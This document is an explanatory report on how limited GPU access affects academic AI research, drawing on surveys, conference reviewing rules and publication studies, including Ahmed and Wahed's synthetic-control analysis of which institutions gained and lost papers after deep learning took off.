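Switzerland has about a tenth of Germany's population but nearly half as many of these GPUs. The German and Spanish machines also serve researchers in other European countries. The British government has promised to expand the programme that includes Isambard-AI to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030, as Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*.

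The index counts only Nvidia chips, so it leaves out some of the largest research machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 AMD GPUs, and university scientists can apply to use it. The index lists no machines in Africa, Latin America or mainland China. China certainly has large ones, so a region's absence from the index is only weak evidence that it has none.

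Rich countries can be short of public machines too. The index counts 16 A100s in Gadi, an Australian national supercomputer, but not Gadi's older GPUs. *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that AI research is adding to demand for Australia's overstretched supercomputers, and that academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

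Researchers in poorer countries can rent from the same international cloud companies, but they pay roughly the same dollar prices out of much smaller budgets. Training Pythia-1B once costs about $2,100 at October's rental price. That is about five months' income for a PhD student paid $400 a month, a figure invented for illustration. The free alternatives are running small experiments on open-weight models or working with a collaborator abroad whose institution lets outsiders use its cluster.

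## How limited compute changes what researchers study

Suppose a PhD student with four A100s wants to know whether removing medical misinformation from a language model's training text improves the model's health advice. The direct test is to pre-train two large models, one on all the text and one on the filtered text, and compare their answers. If the models were the size of Apertus, pre-training each one would take about 170 years on four GPUs running day and night.

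A student who lacks the compute to study a question could drop it. Dropped questions are hard to count because people outside the research group usually never hear of them.

The student could instead study the question in a much smaller model. There is time for about 41 runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, enough to try several filters and repeat each one. The result may be new, but a model that small has little medical knowledge and will give poor advice with or without the filter, so readers may reasonably doubt that the finding applies to the models people use.

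The student could also download a large open-weight model and fine-tune it on accurate medical text. This would be affordable, and the paper would be about a model that many people care about. But the student would be studying a different question, because nobody can remove a text from a model's training after the fact. Anyone else with a few GPUs can also download the model, so another group may publish the same idea first.

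A student with limited compute can also move to a topic that needs little of it, such as theory or designing better tests of AI medical advice. The student then competes with fewer well-equipped groups, but loses time learning a new area and may find fewer readers there.

### Who trains the largest models

Some researchers have stopped training large models, or never started. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues used a database of about 650 notable models. They kept those that had set a new best result, had historical importance or ranked among the most cited of their time. They left out models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies find users more easily than universities do. They then looked at the quarter of models that used the most compute for their period.

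In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65% of compute-heavy models. By the early 2020s they built about 10%, and in 2022 teams made up only of company researchers built around 81%. The threshold for "compute-heavy" rises each year with the field, so a university could train bigger models every year and still fall below it.

The gap was widest for large language and image-generating models. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest such model from an academic-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the divide may be narrower in China, where laboratories with generous public funding train large models.

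In the few years since, universities have almost disappeared from the list. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), including 42 from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Industry and academia produced five jointly, and academia produced one by itself, up from none in 2024 according to Allen and Taufer. These figures cover all notable models, not only the most compute-heavy quarter, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier series.

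Companies' and academics' foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt, differ in size as well as number. Stanford HAI noted in its work on academia's role in AI that many companies' models are more than 50 times larger than those from academics.

A count of models leaves out university work such as datasets, tests, proofs and ideas that companies later build into their own models. In 2024, academia still produced 68.1% of AI publications and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, which excluded papers with unknown institutional affiliations. Most academics are therefore publishing about something other than large models they trained themselves.

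### Working on other people's models

Many academics study models that companies have released. An early example is BERT, a Google language model that anyone could download from 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers that studied or adapted BERT or a close relative, excluding those that used one only for comparison. They found 20 in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021. NeurIPS was growing too, but their share of all papers there still doubled, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

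When a company openly releases a model, a researcher with four GPUs receives a large subsidy, because the company has already paid for pre-training and the hard engineering. The company also gains, because outsiders test the model and suggest improvements, and future employees arrive already knowing it. The choice of what to release also influences what outsiders study. When the developers of OPT, a family of open language models, released it in 2022, they said this could help outside researchers make such models more robust and less biased.

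Open-weight models are less useful for studying how training shaped a model. The student asking about medical misinformation would need to know what text the model was trained on, and preferably to retrain it without some of that text. Developers rarely make that possible. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 they released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code and made the code fully open for only four. The most common form of release, for 45 models, was paid access through the company's own servers, which lets researchers query a model but not examine its parameters.

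Academics with limited compute can still study how a finished model behaves, how to adapt it efficiently and, if it is open-weight, what happens inside it. They mostly cannot study how to pre-train a large model well. Besiroglu and colleagues found this split when they compared leading papers on language from industry and academia. The industry papers often dealt with splitting a training run across many chips, saving memory and keeping long runs stable, while the academic papers mostly did not.

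### Topics with more and less academic work

Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning to see whether academics write a smaller share of the papers as a subfield uses more compute. They compared the change between 2012 and 2021 in how often abstracts used words linked to heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale", with the change in the share of papers written only by academics. A 10% rise in the compute words went with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was steeper in natural language processing (2.43%) and language modelling (2.76%).

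On the graph, the academic-only share falls by about 1.2 percentage points for every 10% rise in how often abstracts use these words. A subfield whose abstracts used them 50% more often in 2021 than in 2012 would have lost about six points. That is noticeable over nine years, but far smaller than the collapse in academic labs' share of the largest models.

The word count is a rough measure of compute because the list also includes "size", "memory", "days" and "deeper", which appear in plenty of papers that need little hardware. The team built the list by picking out words that seemed relevant from the abstracts of papers about models that took at least 10¹⁹ operations to train. That is not much by today's standards, about nine hours on one A100 at full speed. The team reports that other reasonable choices of words give the same general picture.

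It is harder to work out why the academic share of papers in a subfield falls. When a subfield becomes commercially valuable, companies bring in GPUs and hire people to work on it and publish, so the academic share falls even if academics write as many papers as before. Academics who collaborate with a company also stop counting as academic-only, though they may be doing the work they wanted to do. Others may choose to leave the subfield. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that small improvements in a well-explored area can be worth a lot to a company but offer an academic little that is scientifically new.

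In *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu sorted papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2010 to 2022 into topics and identified which were growing. They ranked institutions by estimated research spending instead of comparing them by sector, and called the top 10% high-resource. They classified each paper by its highest-ranked institution. High-resource teams published more on growing topics, such as language models and text generation. Teams from the other 90% concentrated on shrinking ones, such as grammar correction and the analysis of sentence structure. The pattern appeared in 2016, 2018 and 2020.

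Their measure of resources is weak evidence about access to GPUs. They trained a statistical model on the computing research budgets of American universities, then used it to estimate spending at every institution, including companies and foreign universities. The model explained about 41% of the variation in spending at universities it had not seen, and its most important inputs were an institution's numbers of papers and citations. "High-resource" therefore means roughly "large and much cited". Growing topics also do not always need more compute. Computational social science was among the fastest growers and can be done with little compute, while machine translation and speech recognition were shrinking even though they can require a lot. Prominent institutions may also make a topic grow by working on it.

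Liang and Yu also found that among citations from teams outside the top 10% to work from inside it, the share that used the cited team's methods, data or tools fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 0.14 points in the field as a whole. They read this as a sign that poorer teams find it increasingly hard to build on the work of richer ones. The growth in BERT papers suggests the opposite. The conflict may arise partly because Liang and Yu's data covered only citations to papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP conferences, and so missed citations to models described elsewhere. Gaps in resources and topic popularity also explained less than 1% of the variation in how often papers reused each other's methods.

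### Is compute the binding constraint?

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed researchers to find out whether compute is the *binding constraint* on AI research, meaning the input whose shortage limits a project so that more of any other input would not help. Their survey is the main evidence that compute was not the binding constraint for most researchers.

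The team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed 27,172 people with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Authors at companies publish less often in these places, so the team added 3,894 people with AI jobs whom it found through LinkedIn. It received 533 responses, 410 of them complete, from about 1.7% of the people on the list, and most came in June 2022. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

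Respondents rated what had made the project that contributed most to their field in the previous five years succeed. Ninety percent called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. When asked what they would spend the money on first if the budget of their current project doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

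Lack of compute seems to have led respondents to revise projects more often than to drop them. Over the previous two years, most had rejected at least one project for lack of compute, though 43% never had. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute, and they did this about as often as they revised one for lack of people.

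These answers depend on what people had already decided to study. Suppose a group with one student and four GPUs, which has 492 GPU-days in a 123-day project, chooses a fine-tuning study that needs 100 GPU-days and all of the student's time (invented figures). Four more GPUs would sit idle, while a second student could start another project, so the professor would truthfully say that people are the constraint. If the same group had chosen the six-run study of Pythia-1B described earlier, which needs about 3,400 GPU-days, the constraint would have been compute. A shortage of compute can therefore lead a group to choose the first project without being mentioned in its answers.

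In an interview for AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they thought academics with little compute worried less than outsiders expected because they had already settled into subfields and projects that did not need much. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers or open up problems that nobody could solve at the time. One respondent to the survey described the same strategy: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

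Gelles and colleagues also found less difference between sectors than they had expected. Academics had spent much less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours. Academics spent less partly because 82% of them used machines their institution already owned, compared with 52% in industry, so many may have seen no bill. GPU-hours also don't account for differences in hardware speed. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. If the same was true of the survey's respondents, academics would have gotten much less computing from the same number of hours. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

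### Why heavy users worried most

In CSET's survey, the respondents who had used the most compute were the most concerned about not having enough in future, and academics among them were more concerned than any other group. Heavy users also chose extra compute as their top budget priority more often than light users did.

Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who like questions that need large runs move into areas where such runs are normal and shortages are harder to work around. Studying how models change as they grow requires training bigger ones, for example, while a researcher who studies small datasets can finish just as many projects without more GPUs. The academics who used the most compute had the needs of company researchers without a company's budget, which would explain why they worried most. If this is right, free compute open to everyone might go mainly to heavy users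 and widen the gap between them and light users.

The list of people to survey left out many of those a compute shortage could have hurt most. Everyone on the academic side had already published at a leading venue, so the list missed people whose papers never got in because their experiments were too small, as well as students who gave up on a PhD. People who had left research might have been on the list, but the survey screened out anyone no longer working on AI. The company side included only people who already had jobs. The sample was also limited to the United States, where the median university has far more money than in most countries. People frustrated about compute may have been more willing to complete the eight-minute questionnaire, which would bias the results in the other direction.

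### What may have changed since 2022

Most respondents answered the survey five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey described compute-intensive work, such as research on large language models, as the concern of a small minority. After the release, these models became the subject of a much larger part of AI research. Stanford HAI counted about 34,000 publications on generative AI in 2024, about 13% of that year's AI publications.

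Among the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, those that sort text or turn it into numbers, BERT's main uses, fell from 57% of downloads in the third quarter of 2022 to under 3% three years later. Text generators rose from 11% to 42% over the same period. Researchers account for only some of these downloads, but a typical language project now probably starts from a much larger model than it did in 2022.

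Survey respondents in 2022 expected compute to matter less in the future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress in the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would in the next. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms was 31% for the previous decade and 53% for the next. That decade is not over, but the compute used to train notable models has kept rising.

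If more researchers now do the kind of work that heavy compute users did in 2022, compute is probably the main constraint for more of them. The complaints about GPU access in Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey fit this, but that survey asked different people a different question, so the two surveys cannot show a trend.

Better open-weight models have expanded what researchers with limited compute can study. Four GPUs could do all the computing for *Latent Introspection* in less than a week, provided that they have enough memory to hold its models of up to 72 billion parameters. In 2022 few academics could have studied a capable model of that size with so little computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no strong correlation between a project's compute and its subject area, its method or whether it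 was academic or industrial. However, this comparison cannot include projects that a shortage of GPUs stopped before they became papers.

Limited compute has sometimes helped academics. Allen and Taufer write that academics have often responded to it with creative ideas that later worked at larger scale. Gelles and colleagues point to researchers who reproduced companies' models at lower cost or with fewer parameters. But no one knows whether a small-scale idea will scale until someone tries it on a large model, and few universities can now run that test.

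## Reviewers who ask for experiments the authors cannot afford

When a paper tests an idea on a small model, a reviewer may add a sentence asking the authors to try it on a large one, and that experiment can take weeks of GPU time.

Compute affects reviews even when nobody asks for more experiments, because reviewers look at the choice of baselines, how well they were tuned and the size of the models. The usual scale of experiments has risen quickly. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected the hardware details reported in 13,921 papers at three leading language conferences. The median combined peak speed of the largest set of GPUs in each paper rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the equivalent of four A100s. Fewer than half of the papers gave enough detail to be counted, but an experiment of ordinary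 size in 2020 could easily look too small to a reviewer now.

### What language researchers reported in 2021

The main evidence on reviewers' requests for expensive experiments comes from Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. They belonged to a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). From 12 to 29 July 2021 they circulated a questionnaire by email to ACL members and on Twitter. Of the 312 people who answered, 38.5% were students and about a quarter were industry researchers.

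Of the 229 people who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% reported fewer than eight. The 87.8% with the fewest GPUs accounted for 9.7% of the total, or about five each. Fifteen people reported more than 100 GPUs, including one who reported 3,000, and together they accounted for 85.6% of the total. Some of them may have counted a whole shared cluster.

In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important to a project because they lacked compute. When asked how often more compute would have led the community to value their work more, for example by accepting a paper, 34.3% answered "often" or "always" and another 34.3% answered "sometimes". These are the respondents' own beliefs, and authors rarely learn what would have changed a reviewer's mind.

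In the survey, 30.1% of respondents (some 94 people) said that in the past three years a reviewer had asked them for experiments beyond their budget. Lee and colleagues then asked them whether the criticism was justified, meaning that the original experiments did not adequately support the paper's main claims. Of those who answered, 65.9% said it was not. About a fifth of all respondents had therefore received a request they considered both unaffordable and unjustified. They were judging criticism of their own papers, so a neutral reader would probably call a smaller share of the requests unjustified.

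Such requests may be rare in any single review and still reach many researchers. In an invented example, a researcher submits six papers in three years, each paper gets three reviews, and each review has a 2% chance of including such a request. About 30% of researchers in that position would receive at least one. If the requests were random, only about one in six of those people would receive a second. In the survey, 77 people had received more than one. The requests seem to go repeatedly to the same researchers, perhaps because they submit more papers or work on topics where large experiments are normal.

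Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between students, professors and company researchers in whether they had received such requests. However, students failed to reproduce earlier results for lack of compute significantly more often than researchers at large companies. This matters in review because a reviewer may ask for a comparison with an earlier method, which the authors may have to retrain themselves.

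The survey may overstate the problem because its respondents were volunteers, and people with a grievance about reviewers had more reason to answer. It may also understate the problem because nobody from Africa responded and only 13.8% of respondents came from Asia and Oceania, so it probably missed many of the researchers with the least hardware. The survey is more than five years old, and no later one appears to have repeated its questions about reviewers. Hao and colleagues have since surveyed 229 first authors, but about the compute they used rather than the requests they received.

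### Fair and unfair requests

A request for another experiment is fair if the paper's claim is unsupported without it. The student in the previous section, who filters medical misinformation out of training text, might test the filter on models of 160 million parameters and conclude that it improves the advice of language models in general. A reviewer could fairly ask for a test on a larger model, because the result may not hold at that size. The student can run the experiment or limit the claim to small models, which costs nothing.

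If the paper claims only that the filter reduces false medical statements in models of that size, and shows this in repeated runs against a well-tuned baseline, the evidence is sufficient. It is then unfair for a reviewer to ask for a run with seven billion parameters because a larger model would make the result more impressive.

A request can be fair even if the authors cannot afford it. A reviewer can fairly object that the authors did not tune a baseline properly, and tuning it may take more runs than the rest of the paper did. Authors who cannot afford a fair request may also be inclined to call it unfair, which is another reason to read the 65.9% cautiously.

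Limiting the claim can also hurt a paper, because readers may find a result about small models less important. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that reviews papers for the ACL conferences, asks for separate scores for soundness and excitement. Reviewers must justify a low soundness score but not a low excitement score, which reflects personal taste. A reviewer who drops an unfair request can therefore still give the paper a low excitement score because its experiments are small.

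### A few days to run the experiment

CVPR released its reviews on 22 January 2026, and replies were due by 29 January. NeurIPS gave authors from 22 to 27 July to write a first reply, and discussion with reviewers then ran until 3 August. The table compares these periods and ICLR's two weeks with the training times from Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark.

| Conference | Days | Runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia on four A100s | Runs of Pythia-1B on four A100s | Runs of Pythia-1B on eight H100s |
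|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, first reply | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVPR | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| NeurIPS, including discussion | 12 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| ICLR | 14 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

These are complete runs, assuming the GPUs start within an hour of the reviews arriving and the code works the first time. A new comparison usually needs at least two runs. The group with eight H100s could finish two billion-parameter runs at ICLR, or at NeurIPS by the end of the discussion period.

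The group with four A100s could not finish even one of the two experiments. If it has a cloud budget, it could rent GPUs to run both for about $4,200 at October's transaction price. It could fine-tune an open-weight model instead of training one, if the reviewer accepts the substitute. It could also argue that the experiments are unnecessary. If that argument fails, the group can run them after the rejection and submit to the next conference, which delays the paper by months.

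### What conferences tell reviewers

ACL Rolling Review applies a test much like the one in the medical example. Reviewers may treat a missing experiment as a reason to reject only if the paper's claim depends on it, and they must explain why. Otherwise, they should list it as a suggestion. They may ask for a comparison with a closed model such as ChatGPT only if it bears directly on the claim. They may not fault a method for falling short of the best published result unless the authors claimed it would do better. But they should object when authors test models of one size and draw conclusions about language models in general.

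In the 2021 survey, 83.7% of respondents wanted reviewers to justify requests for more experiments, and these rules largely require that. Lee and colleagues also suggested that reviewers consider the compute budget stated in the paper. The rule on extra experiments, however, depends on the paper's claim, not on what the authors can afford.

CVPR allows reviewers to request only small experiments that authors could run during the reply period "with academic resources". Under a motion its parent committee passed in 2018, reviewers should not request substantial new experiments or penalise authors for lacking them. Under a second motion, from 2024, reviewers should justify any decision based on a comparison with a published method that authors would have to rebuild because its code, data or trained models are not public. But CVPR does not define academic resources, and a reviewer at Harvard,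 where one user can have 16 GPUs at a time, may have a very different idea of them from a student with two gaming cards.

The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) goes furthest. In 2026 it told reviewers not to request any new experimental results, and authors have one page for their reply. In 2025 CoRL also told authors that they could ignore such requests and that area chairs would not hold it against them. CoRL's *New this year* (2026), the equivalent instructions for authors, no longer includes that assurance.

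NeurIPS lets authors report new results in replies of up to 10,000 characters per review, but they cannot submit a revised paper, and it tells reviewers to base their recommendation on the original submission. It has also added a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for highly original ideas too broad for one paper to validate. This could suit a group that can test a promising idea only at small scale, although the authors still have to support their claims strongly.

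Most of these rules limit what reviewers may ask for but still let authors offer new results. At NeurIPS and CVPR, a group with many GPUs can answer a reviewer's doubt with a new result, while a group with few can only reply with arguments. CoRL's 2025 instructions removed that advantage by barring new results from replies. But a group with many GPUs can still guess which experiments reviewers will want and run them before submitting. CoRL's first-round rejections, new in 2026, make this more valuable, because a paper with no score of at least "weak accept" may now be rejected before its authors can reply.

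### Whether reviewers follow the rules

Since October 2024, authors at ACL Rolling Review have been able to report problems with a review, including unnecessary demands for experiments. The area chair decides whether the report has merit. Since May 2025, highly irresponsible reviewers can lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle. The examples given are very short, rude or machine-written reviews, so an excessive request for experiments alone probably would not count.

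Authors who revise and resubmit a paper can ask for the same reviewers, who should then not raise new issues. gucci-j (2025), an author who has been through the process, complained that resubmission does not work as intended because the system deals poorly with reviewers who break the guidelines, though this is one person's experience. ACL Rolling Review is collecting reviews for research, partly because the existing data over-represent papers with good scores, which are least likely to have been rejected for a missing experiment. We will not know whether requests for experiments that authors cannot afford have become rarer until someone compares reviews from before and after the rules changed.

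### Reporting compute

If authors state how much compute they used, a reviewer can judge what further experiments they could reasonably run. NeurIPS requires every author to fill in a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, and its ethics code lists describing the compute needed as one way to make results reproducible. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

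CVPR's form has a different purpose, and reviewers do not see it. The compulsory part covers hardware and takes about five minutes. Authors may add the compute needed to reproduce their main result and the total for the whole project, including failed attempts. Papers that achieve a lot with little compute can win awards. Authors who cannot share this information can submit an explanation instead. The organisers said they might publish correlations between compute and reviewers' scores to support the case for public computing programmes. An attendee, mlhonk (2026), wrote in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* that acceptance rose strongly with the number of GPUs, but gave no figures. Neither this claim nor Hao and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected ICLR papers can show whether reviewers' requests are the reason.

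Authors report more about the GPUs they use than they used to. Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. They checked the software they used against 400 papers that people had read. Hao and colleagues found much lower rates in papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, with only 16.5% stating the number of GPUs, but their software missed many cases. In a sample of 312 papers, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172 and the software found it in 116.

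Hao and colleagues also found that authors reported more at conferences that required reporting. This suggests that the requirements work, but conferences that adopt them may attract authors who would have reported anyway.

Even complete reports of computing resources can mislead a reviewer about what the authors could afford. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs reported in 140 papers with the number each first author gave in the survey. The survey number was higher for 46.4% of the papers and lower for 15%. Some authors explained that they had not counted experiments left out of the final paper, or had reported only the setup that ran most of the experiments.

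### Making room for small experiments

In the 2021 survey, 89.8% said they would consider submitting work on efficient methods to a separate track, and EMNLP, another leading language conference, introduced one in 2022. ACL Rolling Review now lets authors label a paper as a contribution to low-compute settings and efficiency. Such labels can steer a paper towards reviewers who do not expect large experiments, which helps authors who study efficiency itself, such as someone who finds a cheaper way to train a model. But the student with the medical filter uses a small model only because larger ones cost too much. That paper is about medical advice, so it would probably go to reviewers who are used to larger models.

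Released models could help more widely, because authors could download a rival method's trained model instead of training it themselves for a comparison. In the survey, 75.6% of respondents said their work would benefit if developers released small versions alongside large models. The language conference NAACL began awarding badges for sharing in 2022. Lee and colleagues count 175 badges for code and 98 for trained models, but only 20 for results that authors had shown to be reproducible.

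## Which institutions publish at the main conferences

If reviewers mark down small experiments, institutions with little hardware should publish less at the main conferences than they otherwise would. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the first large attempt to measure this. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 selective computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and CVPR, cover AI. The other 47 cover subjects such as software engineering, mobile computing and algorithms.

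Ahmed and Wahed start from a simple model in which an institution's research output depends on five inputs:

$$\text{output} = f(\text{knowledge},\ \text{skills},\ \text{materials},\ \text{equipment},\ \text{effort})$$

In AI, materials are mostly datasets and equipment is mostly compute. More of any input raises output if the others stay the same. An institution does not have to own every input. For example, a university can use a company's GPUs by working with the company's researchers. Ahmed and Wahed expected that when a field comes to depend on costly equipment, the institutions that have it will pull ahead. The formula alone does not imply that other institutions will publish less than before, since they still have the same inputs. They will publish less only if an acceptable paper now takes more equipment, or if papers compete for a limited number of places.

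### The surprise of 2012

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of parameters, made AI research dependent on expensive equipment. In 2012 a team using GPUs to train such a network won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. The result surprised even the organisers, and researchers across AI took up the method. Institutions could not have prepared for a change that hardly anyone expected, so Ahmed and Wahed could treat it as a natural experiment. The change affected AI conferences a great deal and other computer science conferences much less.

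They still needed an estimate of what would have happened at AI conferences without deep learning. Companies might have published more there anyway, and a plain comparison with other conferences works only if both kinds were following parallel trends before 2012, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They therefore used a *synthetic control*, an artificial comparison that combines several conferences so that together they match the AI conference's past. In this invented example, the numbers are papers by company authors:

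| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference | 10 | 12 | 14 | 50 |
| Conference A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conference B | 16 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Average of A and B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 22 |

The average of A and B matches the AI conference in every year before 2012, although neither resembles it alone. If the match had continued, the AI conference would have had 22 company papers in 2015. It had 50, so the estimated effect is 28 papers.

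Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised version of the method. It finds the trends that the comparison conferences share, measures how closely each AI conference followed those trends before 2012, and projects them forward. It can handle all ten AI conferences at once and gives a margin of error. The calculation allows for the total number of papers at each conference, so a group "loses" papers when it has fewer than expected at a conference of that size, even if its actual number of papers went up.

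### Who gained and who lost

The table shows the average change per AI conference per year from 2012 to 2019. University ranks come from the QS World University Rankings. The large technology firms are the 46 on Fortune magazine's list of the world's 500 biggest companies.

| Group | Papers with at least one author from the group | Papers divided among their authors |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
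| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Ahmed and Wahed report a loss of 8 papers for institutions ranked 201 to 300 in one place, but 14 in both their table and introduction. The loss is also about 14 or 15 papers under two other rankings, including the 2011 QS ranking, which deep learning could not have affected.

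Across the ten conferences, universities ranked 201 to 300 together published about 143 fewer papers a year than expected, or 1.4 fewer per university. Each of the top 50 universities published about eight more than expected, and each large technology firm about ten more. The figure for firms is an average over a period of steep growth, from almost no extra papers just after 2012 to about 180 per conference in 2019.

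In the first column, a paper by authors from Google and Stanford counts once for each group. Companies gained about 41 papers per conference written with universities but only about 8 written alone. Of the joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university and 4 involved a university ranked 301 to 500. About two-thirds of the top universities' gain therefore came from papers with a company co-author. The second column avoids the double counting, so it is probably the better guide to who did the work. It shows gains half as large at the top and losses for every group of universities below the top 50.

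Ahmed and Wahed found that historically Black colleges and universities in the United States published 260 papers at AI conferences over the 20 years, 157 of them from South Carolina State University. Microsoft published 3,302, more than these colleges and the country's Hispanic-serving institutions combined. The rise of deep learning had no detectable effect on the number of papers from the historically Black colleges, perhaps because it was already so low.

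### Whether compute was the reason

There is good evidence that the jump in papers from large technology firms after 2012 was specific to AI conferences rather than common to all of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed found no such jump when they ran the same analysis on two software engineering conferences. They also tested AI conferences as if the change had come in 2009, and found no effect between then and 2012.

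The size of the effect is less certain. Researchers who moved into AI from other subjects would have published less at the comparison conferences, making the gains at AI conferences look larger than they were. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this may have inflated their later estimates for companies.

The cause of this concentration in publishing is harder to identify, because deep learning made several inputs more valuable at once. It needed GPUs, large datasets, which companies collect from their users, and people who knew how to get the networks to train. Ahmed and Wahed stress that such people were scarce, and some professors left for companies. A university that lost its only deep learning expert would probably have published less at NeurIPS even if it had plenty of GPUs.

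Their main evidence on the role of compute comes from the words in abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. Authors at large technology firms used deep learning terms most often, and they and authors at top universities mentioned GPUs more than others did. Authors at universities ranked 301 to 500 wrote more about the cost of computation and about older methods, such as support vector machines, which usually need little compute. A shortage of GPUs would produce this pattern, but a department with nobody trained in deep learning would also keep using the older methods.

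Ahmed and Wahed also checked whether the changes grew with the amount of compute used for famous AI models, based on OpenAI's estimates for each year. They found that as compute rose, companies gained most, top universities gained a little, and universities ranked below 100 lost ground. But the measure has only one value per year for the whole world, so it cannot show which universities had GPUs, and anything else that grew after 2012 would fit the results too. The measure also depends heavily on the final year, 2019, which accounts for about 85% of the compute in all 20 years combined.

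The losses do not closely follow the rankings either. Universities ranked 301 to 500 presumably had the fewest GPUs, yet as a group they lost less than those ranked 201 to 300. The two groups published similar numbers of papers per conference across computer science, so the lower-ranked group did not lose less because it had fewer papers to lose.

Ahmed and Wahed make a strong case that deep learning concentrated publishing in fewer institutions, and a weaker one that lack of compute was the main cause. Settling the cause would require knowing how many GPUs each university had, to see whether mid-ranked universities with good hardware kept up, and they had no such data.

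### Papers with a company author

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 follow-up that Ahmed and Wahed published in *Science* with Neil Thompson of MIT. They found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one company author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Companies, alone or with universities, held the best results on 20 standard AI tests 91% of the time from 2020 on, up from 62% before 2017. They also built nearly all of the largest models.

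Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research showed academics getting priced out. The publication figures support this less strongly than the figures on large models do, because a paper needs only one company author to count towards the 38%. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers about 59,000 papers on language processing. Of these, 27.65% had a company author, but only 2.68% had company authors alone, so academics took part in about nine in ten of the papers with a company author. EMNLP had the highest share of papers with a company author, at more than a third, and its share has risen steeply since 2016.

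Companies seem to concentrate on prestigious conferences. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study by Färber and Tampakis of about 72,000 purely academic AI papers, 3,800 joint academic-industry papers and 1,500 from companies alone. Companies contributed to only about 7% of these papers, far below their share at the main conferences.

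Counts like these also depend on how researchers classify authors. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a paper as a collaboration if it lists both an academic and a company affiliation, so one professor with a part-time company job could meet that test alone. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) found that many leading authors at NeurIPS now hold both academic and company posts. Affiliations can also understate company influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) points out that earlier studies relied on them and so missed company funding for academics' work.

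### Conferences that doubled in size

The conferences have grown a lot since Ahmed and Wahed's data ended. The largest in their data had 1,648 papers in a year. MyHuiban, a site that collects conference statistics, lists 3,222 accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2023 and 4,043 in 2024. The number reached 5,290 in 2025 and 7,896 in 2026, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. ICML grew even faster, from 12,107 submissions and 3,260 accepted papers in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers in 2026 (ICML, 2026).

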